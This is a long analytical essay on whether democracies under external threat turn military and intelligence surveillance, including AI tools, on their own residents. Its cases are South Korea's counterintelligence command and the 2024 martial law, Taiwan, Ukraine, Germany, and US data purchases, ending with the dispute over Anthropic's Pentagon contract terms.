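The job of South Korea's military counterintelligence command was to catch spies and stop leaks in the armed forces, but it also collected information on soldiers' loyalties. *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command* (Bahk, 2026) reports that those in power often misused it to gather information on political opponents. General Chun Doo-hwan was running the command when he began his seizure of power in December 1979.

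In 1990 a conscript named Yoon Seok-yang deserted with files showing that the command was watching about 1,300 civilians, including opposition leaders and a Catholic cardinal. The defence minister and the head of the command lost their jobs, and the command got a new name. In 1998 the Supreme Court held the state liable for the surveillance.

The sinking of the ferry Sewol in April 2014 killed 304 people, most of them schoolchildren. The command set up a task force that spent months collecting information on the victims' families, including their political views. There was no plausible link to North Korea, and the external threat explains less of this case than of any other South Korean case. The families wanted an inquiry that could embarrass President Park Geun-hye, and the command was a permanent organisation with spare capacity and no outside supervision.

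In early 2017, with the Constitutional Court about to rule on Park's impeachment, the command drafted a plan for martial law in case protests got out of control. A more detailed version covered censoring the press and arresting opposition lawmakers so that parliament would not have the votes to lift martial law. The plan was never carried out and became public in July 2018. That September, President Moon Jae-in replaced the command with a new one that had about 30% fewer staff.

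The 2018 reform did not last. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government renamed the command in 2022 and widened its powers in 2023. It could do both by presidential decree, without parliament's approval.

### The night of 3 December 2024

Yoon declared martial law on television at about 10:30 pm. He said it would protect the country from "North Korean communist forces" and eradicate pro-North "anti-state forces", language that echoed the National Security Act. No attack was under way, and most of the speech was about the opposition, which controlled parliament and had been impeaching officials and cutting the budget.

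In a speech nine days after sending troops to the election commission, Yoon justified the move partly by the risk that North Korean hackers could get into its computers. The NIS had found weaknesses in those systems in 2023 but no evidence that anyone had altered votes. Yoon could therefore cite real weaknesses, but they did not justify sending soldiers in at night without a warrant.

The military's counter-intelligence command was to run the investigations. Choi Ki-chul (2026), reporting the later verdicts for the news site iNews24, described a memo by the command's head, Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung. It covered a joint investigation headquarters of soldiers, prosecutors and police, the arrest of 14 prominent people, places to hold them, and the seizure of the election commission's servers. The Defense Intelligence Command, which normally gathers intelligence on the North, was to seize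 and question election staff, although it has no power to investigate anyone in peacetime. This is migration in the sense used earlier, but of an organisation.

Soldiers and police surrounded the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members demands it. Lawmakers got past the blockade, some by climbing the fence, and at about 1 am all 190 who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. The cabinet lifted it before dawn.

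The opposition didn't rally to the leader and parliament kept its veto, contrary to what Gibler's theory predicts for a country whose territory is under threat. Perhaps people discount a warning they have heard for decades, or perhaps hardly anyone believed this one.

### Who refused, and who was merely slow

Hong Jang-won, the deputy director of the NIS, testified that Yoon phoned to tell the agency to help the counter-intelligence command round people up. Hong said that Yeo then read out a list of people and asked for help finding them, and that the NIS did nothing. Yoon disputes this account. The command's own lawyers objected to taking the election servers, and the teams it sent stalled on the way and never went in.

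Some commanders obeyed but limited the force their troops could use. Choi reported that Lee Jin-woo, the head of the Capital Defense Command, told troops to go unarmed, and that Park An-su, the army chief of staff, forbade special forces to use tasers or blank rounds. The judges gave both men some credit for this, but attributed the lack of violence at parliament to the passivity of the officers and soldiers there and to citizens who resisted. They held that the lack of violence did not excuse Lee, who had also passed on Yoon's order to drag lawmakers out of the chamber.

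South Korea belongs in the corner of Desch's table where external and internal threats are both high, at least if one counts the domestic enemies its governments believed they faced. An elected civilian gave the orders that night, and the country was better off because some of the people who received them disobeyed. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that equates safety with obedience.

The episode also suggests that replacing people with software could weaken a safeguard. Soldiers who dislike an order can carry it out slowly while they wait to see how events unfold, and some of the troops sent to copy a server reportedly stopped for noodles on the way. An analyst using software to search phone and payment records could locate 14 people in minutes, which would leave no such room for delay. This is an inference from how soldiers behaved, since no source describes AI playing any part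 in the martial law. But Yeo had to ask other agencies to find the people on his list, and that request created witnesses.

The NIS and the military command offer a rough comparison of two kinds of reform. Parliament had removed the NIS's domestic powers by law, whereas governments had reorganised the command by decree three times. The command took part in the December 2024 martial law declaration, while the NIS largely did not. I would not put too much weight on this comparison, because Hong's refusal was a personal choice, and prosecutors later charged the NIS director with failing to alert parliament.

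### A threat made to order

Judges have found that Yoon also tried to create the threat he needed for martial law. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun, the former defence minister, to 23 years each for sending drones over Pyongyang several times from October 2024. Yeo received ten years. The lower court had given Yoon and Kim 30 years and Yeo 15. According to Lee Yoon-seok (2026) of the news agency Newsis, the court found that Yoon had planned the flights with Kim from the start to create the conditions for martial law, and that the flights had harmed South Korea's own military interests.

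North Korea denounced the flights but did not attack. The court heard the case behind closed doors, so outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. The Supreme Court may still review the case.

If the finding stands, it is the strongest evidence of pretext in any country covered so far, and it resembles the war scares in Lasswell's garrison state. It also makes threat harder to measure. A researcher who counted border incidents in late 2024 would have recorded a rising danger from the North and then a crackdown at home, and could easily have concluded that the first caused the second.

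### The verdicts

Parliament impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024 by 204 votes to 85, with 12 members of the ruling party in favour, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*. The Constitutional Court rejected his lawyers' argument that judges could not review a declaration of martial law. It reasoned that impeachment exists to protect the constitution even from highly political decisions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. All eight judges voted on 4 April 2025 to remove Yoon from office.

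The criminal cases have taken longer. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. In September another court sentenced five commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison, and Yeo received the longest term, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The former head of the special forces unit that entered parliament received 12 years, Jang Hee-yeon (2026) reported for Asia News Agency.

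The judges in these trials described the plot somewhat differently. Those who sentenced Yoon said it did not look meticulously planned, which was one reason they gave him life in prison rather than death. Those who sentenced Yeo found that he had prepared for a long time and that events largely followed his memo. Both may be right, since an agency can have a detailed plan on file while the president who uses it improvises.

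According to Han Su-hyun (2026), of the news agency News1, Yoon's life sentence was still under appeal at the end of November, with a ruling due on 26 January 2027. His only final sentence is seven years, for offences that include falsifying the martial-law proclamation and using bodyguards to resist arrest. On 19 November the Supreme Court overturned part of the conviction of Han Duck-soo, who was prime minister when Yoon declared martial law. The court required strict proof that a defendant meant to subvert the constitution when carrying out each act.

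### Breaking up the command

In June 2026 the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, announced that the government would dissolve the counter-intelligence command. Ahn said that nobody could carve rotten wood, according to Lee Jong-yoon (2026) of Financial News. The successor bodies started work on 31 July, and Bahk (2026), in *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters*, described how they divide the old command's work:

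- The Defense Counterintelligence Headquarters looks for spies and terrorist threats to the armed forces, and protects defence technology.
- The Defense Security Support Group inspects military units and investigates security breaches.
- The ministry's existing investigation headquarters handles espionage and leaks, with a new cyber forensics unit.

The ministry also abolished the work that had most often served politicians, such as monitoring soldiers' attitudes and collecting gossip about their reputations. It promised an outside inspector general, a compliance committee of civilian experts and regular reports to parliament. At least some of this scrutiny has begun. Jeong So-hee (2026) of iNews24 reported that the National Assembly's Intelligence Committee held an audit at the new headquarters on 30 October, with members of both main parties present.

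Critics quoted by the Seoul newspaper Metro worry that the break-up weakens the country while North Korean and Chinese espionage is growing, and complain that each new government reorganizes military intelligence. The second complaint is fair, but it may be a reason to make reform more durable rather than to avoid it. Splitting investigation from intelligence is a bigger change than the renamings of 1991 and 2018, because a future president would need several agencies to cooperate. But the government again used a presidential decree, so a successor could reverse the split the same way.

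### Tracing patients without spies

South Korea used intrusive surveillance in its response to COVID-19 but barely involved its intelligence agencies, because an earlier epidemic had led it to give surveillance powers to health officials. In 2015 Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) killed 38 people in the country, and the government angered the public by refusing at first to name the affected hospitals. Parliament then amended the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act. Without a judge's approval, health officials could now collect a patient's card payments, travel records, medical records and camera footage, and obtain phone locations through the police.

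From March 2020 a computer system requested and combined most of these records, which cut the time needed to retrace a patient's movements from about a day to about ten minutes. Civilian ministries built the system by adapting software from a "smart city" project. When cases rose, soldiers helped with interviews and paperwork under the direction of the health authorities.

The powers were in some ways broader than those Israel gave the Shin Bet, since Israel's phone database held no card payments or camera footage. But the South Korean law was already almost five years old, and it named the types of data officials could collect. It also required officials to tell people their records had been collected, and to destroy the records when the work was done. An agency whose methods are secret could do hardly any of this.

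The system still did harm under civilian control. Local governments published patients' routes in such detail that strangers could guess the patients' identities. After an outbreak in the Itaewon district of Seoul in May 2020, phone companies handed over details of more than 10,000 people whose phones had been near its nightclubs, several of them popular with gay men. Most of those people were not infected. In 2024, the Constitutional Court upheld the power to collect such data.

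The threat from the North did contribute indirectly. After the commando raid of 1968, the government gave every resident a registration number, partly to help detect infiltrators. Banks, hospitals and phone companies came to rely on the number or on identity checks tied to it, which makes records from different sources unusually easy to join. Like Israel's phone database, the registration system covered everyone from the start, and its uses spread long after the raid.

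### Faces at the airport

In October 2021 it emerged that the Justice Ministry had given private companies access to about 170 million facial images of travellers, roughly a third of them South Koreans, without asking the travellers. The images were for training AI to identify people at airports and track suspicious behaviour. The privacy regulator ruled in 2022 that this use fell within the purposes of immigration control, but fined the ministry one million won (under $1,000) for not disclosing that it had outsourced the work.

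This was a very large domestic use of AI, but it was not a case of military AI moving into domestic use. A civilian ministry tried to build a new tool from pictures it had collected at the border. Any country with busy airports could do the same, whether or not it had an enemy, so the abandoned project is better evidence of weak privacy enforcement than of the effect of the North Korean threat.

### Did any defence AI move?

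None of the South Korean cases described here involves a defence AI system that a domestic agency later used, though a few involve older tools. In 2019 a lawmaker, Chun Jung-bae, published documents indicating that military counter-intelligence had used radio-monitoring equipment to listen to some 22,000 calls in 2014 while hunting for the owner of the Sewol ferry. In 2015 leaked emails showed that the NIS had bought spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team. The agency said it used the software against North Korean targets, and nobody proved that it had spied on citizens at home.

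The evidence is therefore mostly about the organisations' staff, files and habit of treating critics as helpers of the enemy. It is weak support for the claim that defence AI has not been used domestically, because the agencies that would know are secretive, and most of their past conduct was exposed only by a deserter, a leak or a change of government. The new counter-intelligence headquarters plans to acquire advanced equipment, and a command that once needed a task force to profile a few hundred families could now use AI to do so with very little labour.

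South Korea's main AI law would not do much to prevent this. The AI Basic Act, which parliament passed three weeks after the declaration of martial law and which took effect in January 2026, does not apply to AI that the state develops and uses only for defence or national security. A defence system that police borrowed for ordinary crime should therefore lose the exemption. The Act also classes the analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations as "high-impact", which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. But the exemption would still cover a system that an agency kept for national security and used against residents it suspected of helping the North. The data protection law has a similar gap for personal information collected for national security analysis.

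## Do other threatened democracies behave the same way?

Israel and South Korea both live under severe threat, and both have used security agencies on their own residents. Taiwan, Ukraine and Germany help test whether the threat explains this, because threat and restraint vary among them. Taiwan faces an enemy as dangerous as South Korea's but gave up a central identity system. Ukraine adopted face recognition within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Germany had some of the weakest intelligence agencies in Europe until Russian sabotage became a political issue.

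### Taiwan and the database an enemy could steal

China claims Taiwan, has never ruled out taking it by force, and sends aircraft and ships around the island almost daily. If Gibler is right, a threat to territory should strengthen the leader. But Taiwan's government tried and failed to introduce a powerful new identity system.

All Taiwanese citizens must have a paper identity card. From 2015 the government planned to replace it with a chip card that would also serve as the certificate people use to identify themselves online (Ho 2020, Open Culture Foundation). A trial was due in January 2021 and a national rollout that July. The project was worth NT$4.8 billion (about US$171 million), according to Biometric Update's *Taiwan digital ID delayed until privacy regulation passes*.

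Civil rights groups objected that the government could use Taiwan's planned digital ID card to track people's daily lives. They also warned that stolen or leaked card data would harm national security (Taipei Times, 2020). The warning about theft appealed to people whom the privacy objection might not have moved. That November, legislators from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which is more wary of China than the other main party, joined the call to suspend the plan. Critics also worried about the card manufacturer's relationship with the Chinese government (Taipei Times, 2020). The mayor of Hsinchu, the only city still due to hold a trial, wanted to delay it (ECCT, *MOI halts eID plan*, 2021). On 21 January 2021 the cabinet suspended the card until a specific law governed it (Focus Taiwan, *Digital ID card plan suspended*, 2021).

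Merging government databases does not increase the average amount of data stolen if the merged database is as hard to break into as each separate one. Suppose a country keeps ten databases, and hackers have a 5% chance of getting into each one in a given year. On average, they steal half a database a year. If the government merges all ten behind one equally secure login, the average stays the same, because there is now a 5% chance of losing all ten. The security case against merging therefore depends on joined records being worth more to an enemy than the same records apart. A list that connects faces, home addresses and employers would help an invader find officers and their families, and an enemy will put its best hackers on the most valuable target. However, one well-defended database may be safer than ten neglected ones.

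The danger was real. In October 2022, a seller on a hacking forum offered what they claimed were the household registration records of all 23 million people in Taiwan.

This argument is about hackers, so any protection it gives people from their own government is incidental. A government could answer it by making the database more secure or keeping it secret. The argument is also weak against an AI model that searches records the state already holds. Israel also faces hostile hackers and still runs the Tool.

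Taiwan's health insurance database is a better test of whether the state may reuse data, a step that most migration depends on. Enrolment covered more than 99.9% of the population by 2014, and researchers had been able to use anonymised files since 2000, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Seven rights advocates objected in 2012. In August 2022 the Constitutional Court accepted that the state could use the data for research, but ruled that the lack of independent oversight and of any way to opt out was unconstitutional. It gave the government three years to fix this. Legislators passed a law with an opt-out on 2 December 2025, the Taipei Times (2025) reported, almost four months after the deadline.

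The objectors had therefore waited 13 years. The ruling may not help much in the next dispute either. In *Commentary on Taiwan Constitutional Court Judgment No. 111-Hsien-Pan-13*, the legal scholar Chang argues that it gives almost no guidance on designing the rules. China played no obvious part in the case. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights, one of the groups behind it, blamed the "autocratic mentality of the former regime", which had kept Taiwan under martial law from 1949 to 1987.

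Taiwan has been less restrained towards people it suspects of helping China. In March 2025 President Lai Ching-te called China a "foreign hostile force" and announced 17 measures against infiltration. The most prominent would bring back military judges to try serving soldiers accused of crimes such as spying. Taiwan had ended peacetime military trials in 2013, after a conscript died from abusive punishment. Such measures need legislation, and opposition parties have held a majority in the legislature since 2024. None of this concerns AI, but it fits the familiar pattern of a threatened country searching for enemies among its own people. Chinese agents have in fact recruited Taiwanese officers.

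The main threat to Taiwan's Constitutional Court has come from domestic politics. In December 2024, when the court had only eight justices, the opposition majority passed a rule requiring at least ten to hear a case. The court was largely paralysed for a year, until five justices ruled the change unconstitutional. During that year, it probably could not have ruled on a challenge to a new surveillance power.

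### Ukraine and a tool that started with the police

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from social media and sold police a service that matches a face against them. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began, it gave Ukraine free access. The defence ministry used it to identify dead Russian soldiers, and officials contacted some of their families. Another proposed use was to check people at checkpoints. By November 2023, TIME reported, more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies were using the tool, and it had helped them identify over 230,000 Russians in Ukraine as well as Ukrainian collaborators.

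Clearview's software took an unexpected path, from American police to a foreign army at war, and then to that country's police and other civilian agencies. This is not strictly migration, because nobody developed the software for use against a foreign enemy. The war gave the agencies accounts, trained staff and a habit of using the software, all of which can remain afterwards.

Ukraine has a stronger reason to use military AI domestically than any other country considered so far. Russian forces occupied towns where some residents helped them, so police who search for collaborators are looking for people with plausible links to the enemy. Everyone has to pass through a checkpoint, so false matches would make up a larger share of matches there than in those searches, and a soldier in a war zone may act on a false match before anybody checks it.

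The proposed national camera system would reach much further. Draft law 11031, which seven legislators from President Zelensky's party registered on 20 February 2024, would create a single video-monitoring system covering people, vehicles, public places and critical infrastructure, according to Centre UA's *Draft bill # 11031 of February 20, 2024*. Biometric Update's *Ukraine prepares law to unify its biometric surveillance systems* reported that the system could use the national biometric database to recognise faces and could also draw on registers of citizens, vehicles and taxpayers. It quoted the Institute of Mass Information, a Ukrainian media organisation, as saying the wording would legitimise real-time analysis of all video from public places through "the uncontrolled use of artificial intelligence".

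*Security with Several “Buts”*, an analysis by the Ukrainian think tank Agency for Legislative Initiatives, argued that the bill as drafted would not improve security and would create new obstacles to public safety. A lawyer interviewed in UNN's *Lawyer on the draft law on video monitoring* warned of abuse by the interior ministry and of data leaks. The bill went to the law enforcement committee and then onto parliament's agenda. It was still awaiting a vote when ITC.ua's *Big brother is watching you* reported later in 2024 that legislators planned to return to it.

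Taiwan's argument about hacking applies even more strongly in Ukraine. In January 2024 Ukraine's security service said that Russian intelligence had hacked two residential cameras in Kyiv and used them to watch air defences during a missile attack. The service had by then blocked about 10,000 cameras that Russia might exploit. That December, a cyberattack that officials blamed on Russia took the justice ministry's registers offline for weeks. The camera bill would connect cameras to state registers, the kind of target Russia has been attacking. The danger doesn't seem to have ended support for the proposal, perhaps because a country at war cares more about finding saboteurs quickly than about the risk of a later data leak.

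The bill matters most after the war. Martial law lapses unless parliament renews it, usually every 90 days, and the emergency restrictions that depend on it lapse too. An ordinary statute would stay in force. The bill's stated purpose includes everyday public safety as well as state security, so the end of the fighting would not remove the reason for the system. The Ukrainian state also badly wants to find men avoiding conscription, who are not accused of helping Russia. No source says the system is meant for finding them, but that would be an obvious use while conscription lasts.

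The best hope of restraint may be EU law, since Ukraine wants to join the European Union. Biometric Update noted that the system could conflict with the EU's data protection rules and its AI Act, which restricts live face recognition by police in public places. Those rules have exceptions for serious crime and leave national security to member states, so they would limit such a system but not rule it out.

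### Germany before and after the drones

DW's *Unconstitutional?* (2026) explains that West Germany separated its intelligence services from its police after the Second World War in response to the crimes of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police. Apart from defence, the government may deploy the armed forces only where the constitution, known as the Basic Law, expressly allows it.

The best-known German ruling on military-style software concerned the police. In 2018 the state of Hesse gave its police the power to analyse data automatically. *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*, by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (Society for Civil Rights), describes this as part of a nationwide trend towards stricter police laws. The group challenged the power in court. Hesse's platform, hessenDATA, is a version of Palantir's Gotham. If Gotham's origins in American intelligence work count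 as military, then software developed largely in response to threats to the United States was later used to search the records of people in Germany.

In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the part of the Hesse law that allowed data analysis to prevent future crimes, along with a similar rule in Hamburg. Police in Hesse were using the platform thousands of times a year, while Hamburg had not yet used its power. The court's press release, Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), sets out the reasoning:

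1. Using someone's stored data in automated analysis affects their rights, even if the police collected the data lawfully, because the analysis can produce new knowledge about them.
2. How serious this is depends on the data and the method. It is worse if the software uses records of people with no link to crime, makes more errors, discriminates, or reaches conclusions that are hard to trace.
3. If the effect is serious, police need facts pointing to an identifiable danger to something as important as life, limb or liberty.
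4. Police may face a lower threshold if the law limits the data and methods so tightly that the software reveals no more than officers could realistically have found without it, only more slowly.

The Hesse and Hamburg laws failed in court because they set almost no limits on data or methods. They would have allowed self-learning systems and open-ended searches for statistical anomalies. The court judged the laws by what they permitted, so it did not help the states that such technology was not yet available.

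That makes the ruling unusually useful for AI, but the fourth step has a weakness. An LLM that unmasks anonymous accounts may use only clues that a patient investigator could also find, so a court would have to rely on the word "realistically" and ask whether police could ever have investigated so many people by hand.

The court didn't ban the software. It accepted that automated analysis can help prevent serious crime and let Hesse continue under strict conditions until the end of September 2023. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister announced plans for a new legal basis for the state's own system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Federal and state data protection authorities had to remind police and intelligence services of the ruling three months later (Datenschutzkonferenz's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei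 und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023)).

The external threat has grown since then, and the debate has moved to the armed forces and intelligence services. Federal police recorded over 1,000 suspicious drone flights in 2025. In August 2026 a drone carrying military explosives hit the wing of a Ukrainian transport plane at Leipzig airport but did not explode. The airport's sensors had not detected it. DNA on the drone matched traces from a 2024 arson attack on a DHL plane that had been attributed to Russia, according to a Green party motion by von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues (2026), *Deutschland umgehend besser gegen Drohnen sichern*.

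Parliament had already voted in February to let the armed forces use weapons against drones if a state asks for help with a grave danger. Until then, soldiers helping a state could not use force against drones, and could deploy only if the defence and interior ministers agreed. The Greens and the Left voted against the change. The Bundestag interior committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), records their objections. The Left said police would stop buying their own equipment and come to depend on the air force. The Greens said the bill changed almost nothing and left nobody clearly in charge.

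Shooting down a drone is weak evidence that a government is using military tools against its own people, since the pilot may well be abroad. The bill's new airport offence is more telling. It made it a crime to deliberately enter the secure area of an airport if this endangers air traffic, because climate activists had been protesting on runways since 2023. The government expected about 15 such cases a year. The offence is modest and defensible, but it shows how easily a law passed against a foreign enemy can include a measure aimed at protesters.

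After Leipzig, some politicians wanted to go further. Daniel Günther, the premier of Schleswig-Holstein, called for deploying the army at home, arguing that with drones it is hardly possible to tell a foreign threat from a domestic one, according to the aviation site aero.de's *Günter* (2026). He was also considering a change to the Basic Law, Rhein-Zeitung's *Günther* (2026) reported. In *Im Zweifel ist alles Verteidigung*, the legal scholar Groh (2026) replied that neither an amendment nor a wider reading of "defence" is necessary, as long as police and soldiers train together. Groh's argument is stronger, because uncertainty about who sent a drone is a reason for police and soldiers to share information quickly, which they can do without a constitutional amendment.

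The reform of the intelligence services is much more relevant to AI. The draft that the cabinet approved in August 2026 would let the foreign and domestic services analyse large volumes of data with AI and match faces against images on the internet. According to the Society for Civil Rights, it would also give the domestic service live access to public and private cameras and let the foreign service operate inside Germany, which would be migration of an organisation. The draft also moved most oversight from the data protection commissioner to another body. The Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026) records that parliament passed an amended version on 13 November by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions.

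Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt justified the reform by citing sabotage, espionage and cyberattacks from foreign powers, and the threat is real. But an expert quoted in Il Foglio's *This is how Germany is transforming its services* (2026) said that only Austria had stricter limits in Europe, so Germany was also catching up with its neighbours. The far-right AfD, which had backed the drone law, voted against the reform. The domestic intelligence service has monitored the AfD as a suspected extremist group, so the party's members had a personal reason to want a weaker service.

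### What three more countries can and cannot settle

| | Taiwan | Ukraine | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Chinese forces around the island | Full-scale invasion | Drones and sabotage, no invading army |
| Tool | Chip card and health database, neither military | Face search first sold to American police | Palantir software, intelligence services, anti-drone weapons |
| Who pushed | Interior and health officials | Defence ministry, then ruling-party legislators | State police, then the federal government |
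| On whom | Everyone | Russian soldiers, suspected collaborators, people at checkpoints | Anyone in the records searched |
| What slowed it | Fear of Chinese hacking, the ruling party's own legislators, a court | Little so far | A court, until parliament widened the services' powers |

Taiwan is the only one of the six countries where fear of the foreign enemy clearly helped stop a government from building a central system. In Israel and South Korea, population-wide databases were already running by the time anyone argued about new uses, so this kind of refusal could not happen there. Taiwan's case suggests that the kind of enemy matters as well as its strength, because a rival that is good at hacking makes a large database look like a liability, while a guerrilla group does not.

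Germany allows a comparison over time because it had the same constitution and the same court before and after drones became a national issue. Its law moved towards stronger powers as the threat grew. American history contains similar before-and-after comparisons, but they involve paper files and phone logs, while the German reform is explicitly about AI. However, Germany also got a new government in 2025, and AI improved greatly over the same years, so either could account for some of the change.

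Taiwan's card disproves the claim that external threat always leads to domestic use, but three cases can't establish how often it does, or why. Even if only three factors mattered, such as the severity of the threat, the independence of the courts and the memory of dictatorship, and each were either high or low, there would be eight combinations, and three countries could cover at most three of them. All three countries also have a dictatorship in living memory, so they can't show how a threatened democracy without one would behave. Taiwan's two decisions concerned ordinary civilian databases, so they are little evidence of what its military intelligence does with AI in secret.

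Germany's new intelligence powers should take effect in early 2027. If the drone flights then stop and the Bundestag keeps every power, that would be better evidence for the ratchet than anything in the three countries so far.

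## Is military AI being turned inward in the United States now?

Germany widened its intelligence agencies' powers by a vote in parliament, while in the United States the biggest public fight over military AI at home has been about the wording of a contract. The American military buys data about people inside the country, and its leaders insist on AI models without supplier restrictions. There is little public evidence that it has used such models on that data to watch residents. Civilian agencies, above all the immigration service, have gone much further in doing this.

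### What the Pentagon buys

Data brokers buy location records from phone apps, combine them with other data and sell them. ACLU and CDT's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a court brief by two civil liberties groups supporting Anthropic, describes the military's purchases. The Defense Intelligence Agency disclosed in a January 2021 memo that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the American records in a separate database. Staff needed approval from agency officials, but not from a judge, to search the database, and had received approval five times.

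Special Operations Command bought Locate X, a product that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see every tracked phone inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. The command said in 2020 that it used the data for missions overseas. X-Mode, a data broker, sold data from a weather app, a dating app and a popular Muslim prayer app to the military. The National Security Agency and several other Pentagon agencies bought "netflow" records, which show which computers connected to each other and can reveal the websites someone visits.

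Location records often come without names, but a phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one school probably belongs to a teacher who lives at that house. AI could make that kind of inference for every phone in a city.

The DIA's five approvals are the best available measure of how often a military agency has searched purchased records for people in the United States. The number is small, but it covers only one agency and dates from before agencies had LLMs.

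### Why the Pentagon does not call this surveillance

A Pentagon spokesman said the department has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News. That assurance depends on what counts as surveillance. The Defense Department's 2016 intelligence manual counts information as publicly available if anyone can subscribe to it or buy it. FISA mainly regulates interception and orders to hand over records. A 1986 law stops phone companies from volunteering customers' records to the government, but it does not cover most data brokers.

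The constitutional argument for buying data without a court order is that a purchase is not a search. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective who bought magazines in a shop had not searched it. In December 2023 Ronald Moultrie, the Pentagon's intelligence chief, told Senator Ron Wyden that no known law or ruling required a court order for data that companies and foreign adversaries could also buy. He has a fair practical point, since it would be odd if Chinese intelligence could buy a list that American intelligence could not. But a foreign agency can't arrest an American in the United States or put them on a watchlist, and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches exist to control those powers.

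*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) is the main obstacle to the Pentagon's view. The Supreme Court held that people keep a privacy interest in their location records even though a phone company holds them, so police generally need a warrant to demand a week of those records. In its 2021 memo, the DIA said that *Carpenter* does not require a warrant for purchases made for intelligence purposes. The ruling did not address collection techniques that involve foreign affairs or national security.

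*Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026) concerned a different kind of demand. Police investigating a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia had a warrant that named no suspect but required Google to find the phones that had been within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery. *Chatrie* may protect people against such "geofence" searches, but it concerned records that the government compelled a company to produce.

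Whether an agency needs a warrant to buy location records depends on why the court required one in *Carpenter*, which is unsettled. If the reason was that a week of movements reveals so much about a person's life, an agency should need a warrant whether it orders the records or buys them. But if the court required one because the government was legally compelling a company to hand over records, buying them from a willing seller would not require a warrant. The first reading seems closer to the court's reasoning, which focused on how much the records reveal, but that case did not involve a purchase.

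In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a policy framework for commercially available information. It requires intelligence agencies to track what they buy and to add safeguards for especially sensitive data, such as records that reveal a lot about Americans, but it doesn't require a warrant. The framework doesn't cover ICE, which isn't part of the intelligence community, and a later administration can rewrite it without congressional approval.

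### Has Maven come home?

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies. Maven puts satellite images, video and other intelligence on one map and helps officers choose targets.

The military used Maven on American soil after Hurricane Helene in 2024, when an Army headquarters used it to share information such as which roads were closed. It tracked damage rather than people, so this barely counts as inward use. A contract that year extended Maven to Northern Command, which runs military operations in and around the United States, so it may well have a role on the Mexican border. But there seems to be no public evidence that anyone has used Maven to choose people inside the country to watch or arrest.

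Palantir's work for ICE is separate and goes back more than a decade. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay the company about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software meant to help it decide whom to deport first, record who leaves voluntarily and manage cases. In January 2026 journalists described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which maps possible targets and estimates how likely each person's address is to be correct. ICE lists ELITE among its uses of AI.

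ICE's case-management system grew out of Gotham, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysts. This is a kind of migration from intelligence work to immigration enforcement, but it happened years before the current wars and disputes. ICE and the Pentagon both buy data-integration software from Palantir, but on present evidence ICE does not use the Pentagon's targeting system.

Other agencies built systems with no publicly known military origin. For example, Customs and Border Protection analyses drivers' journeys and flags "suspicious" ones so that agents can stop and search the drivers, according to the ACLU and CDT.

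### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Before the contract dispute began, defence and intelligence agencies were already using Anthropic's model, Claude. They had used it since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human control. While those bans were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

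The bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Buying location data is probably the best example.

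The Pentagon replied that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change a statute, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier able to withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. A company with different politics could use the same power to block a lawful operation that most voters support.

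The Pentagon's argument is good on who should decide, but weaker on what the law already covers. If mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, a clause banning it should not have restricted the military any further. One likely reason for resisting the clause is that the two sides meant different things by surveillance. Amodei reportedly told staff that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk, though this is one side's account. Another likely reason is that somebody has to interpret the clause. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation would reasonably object to having to do so.

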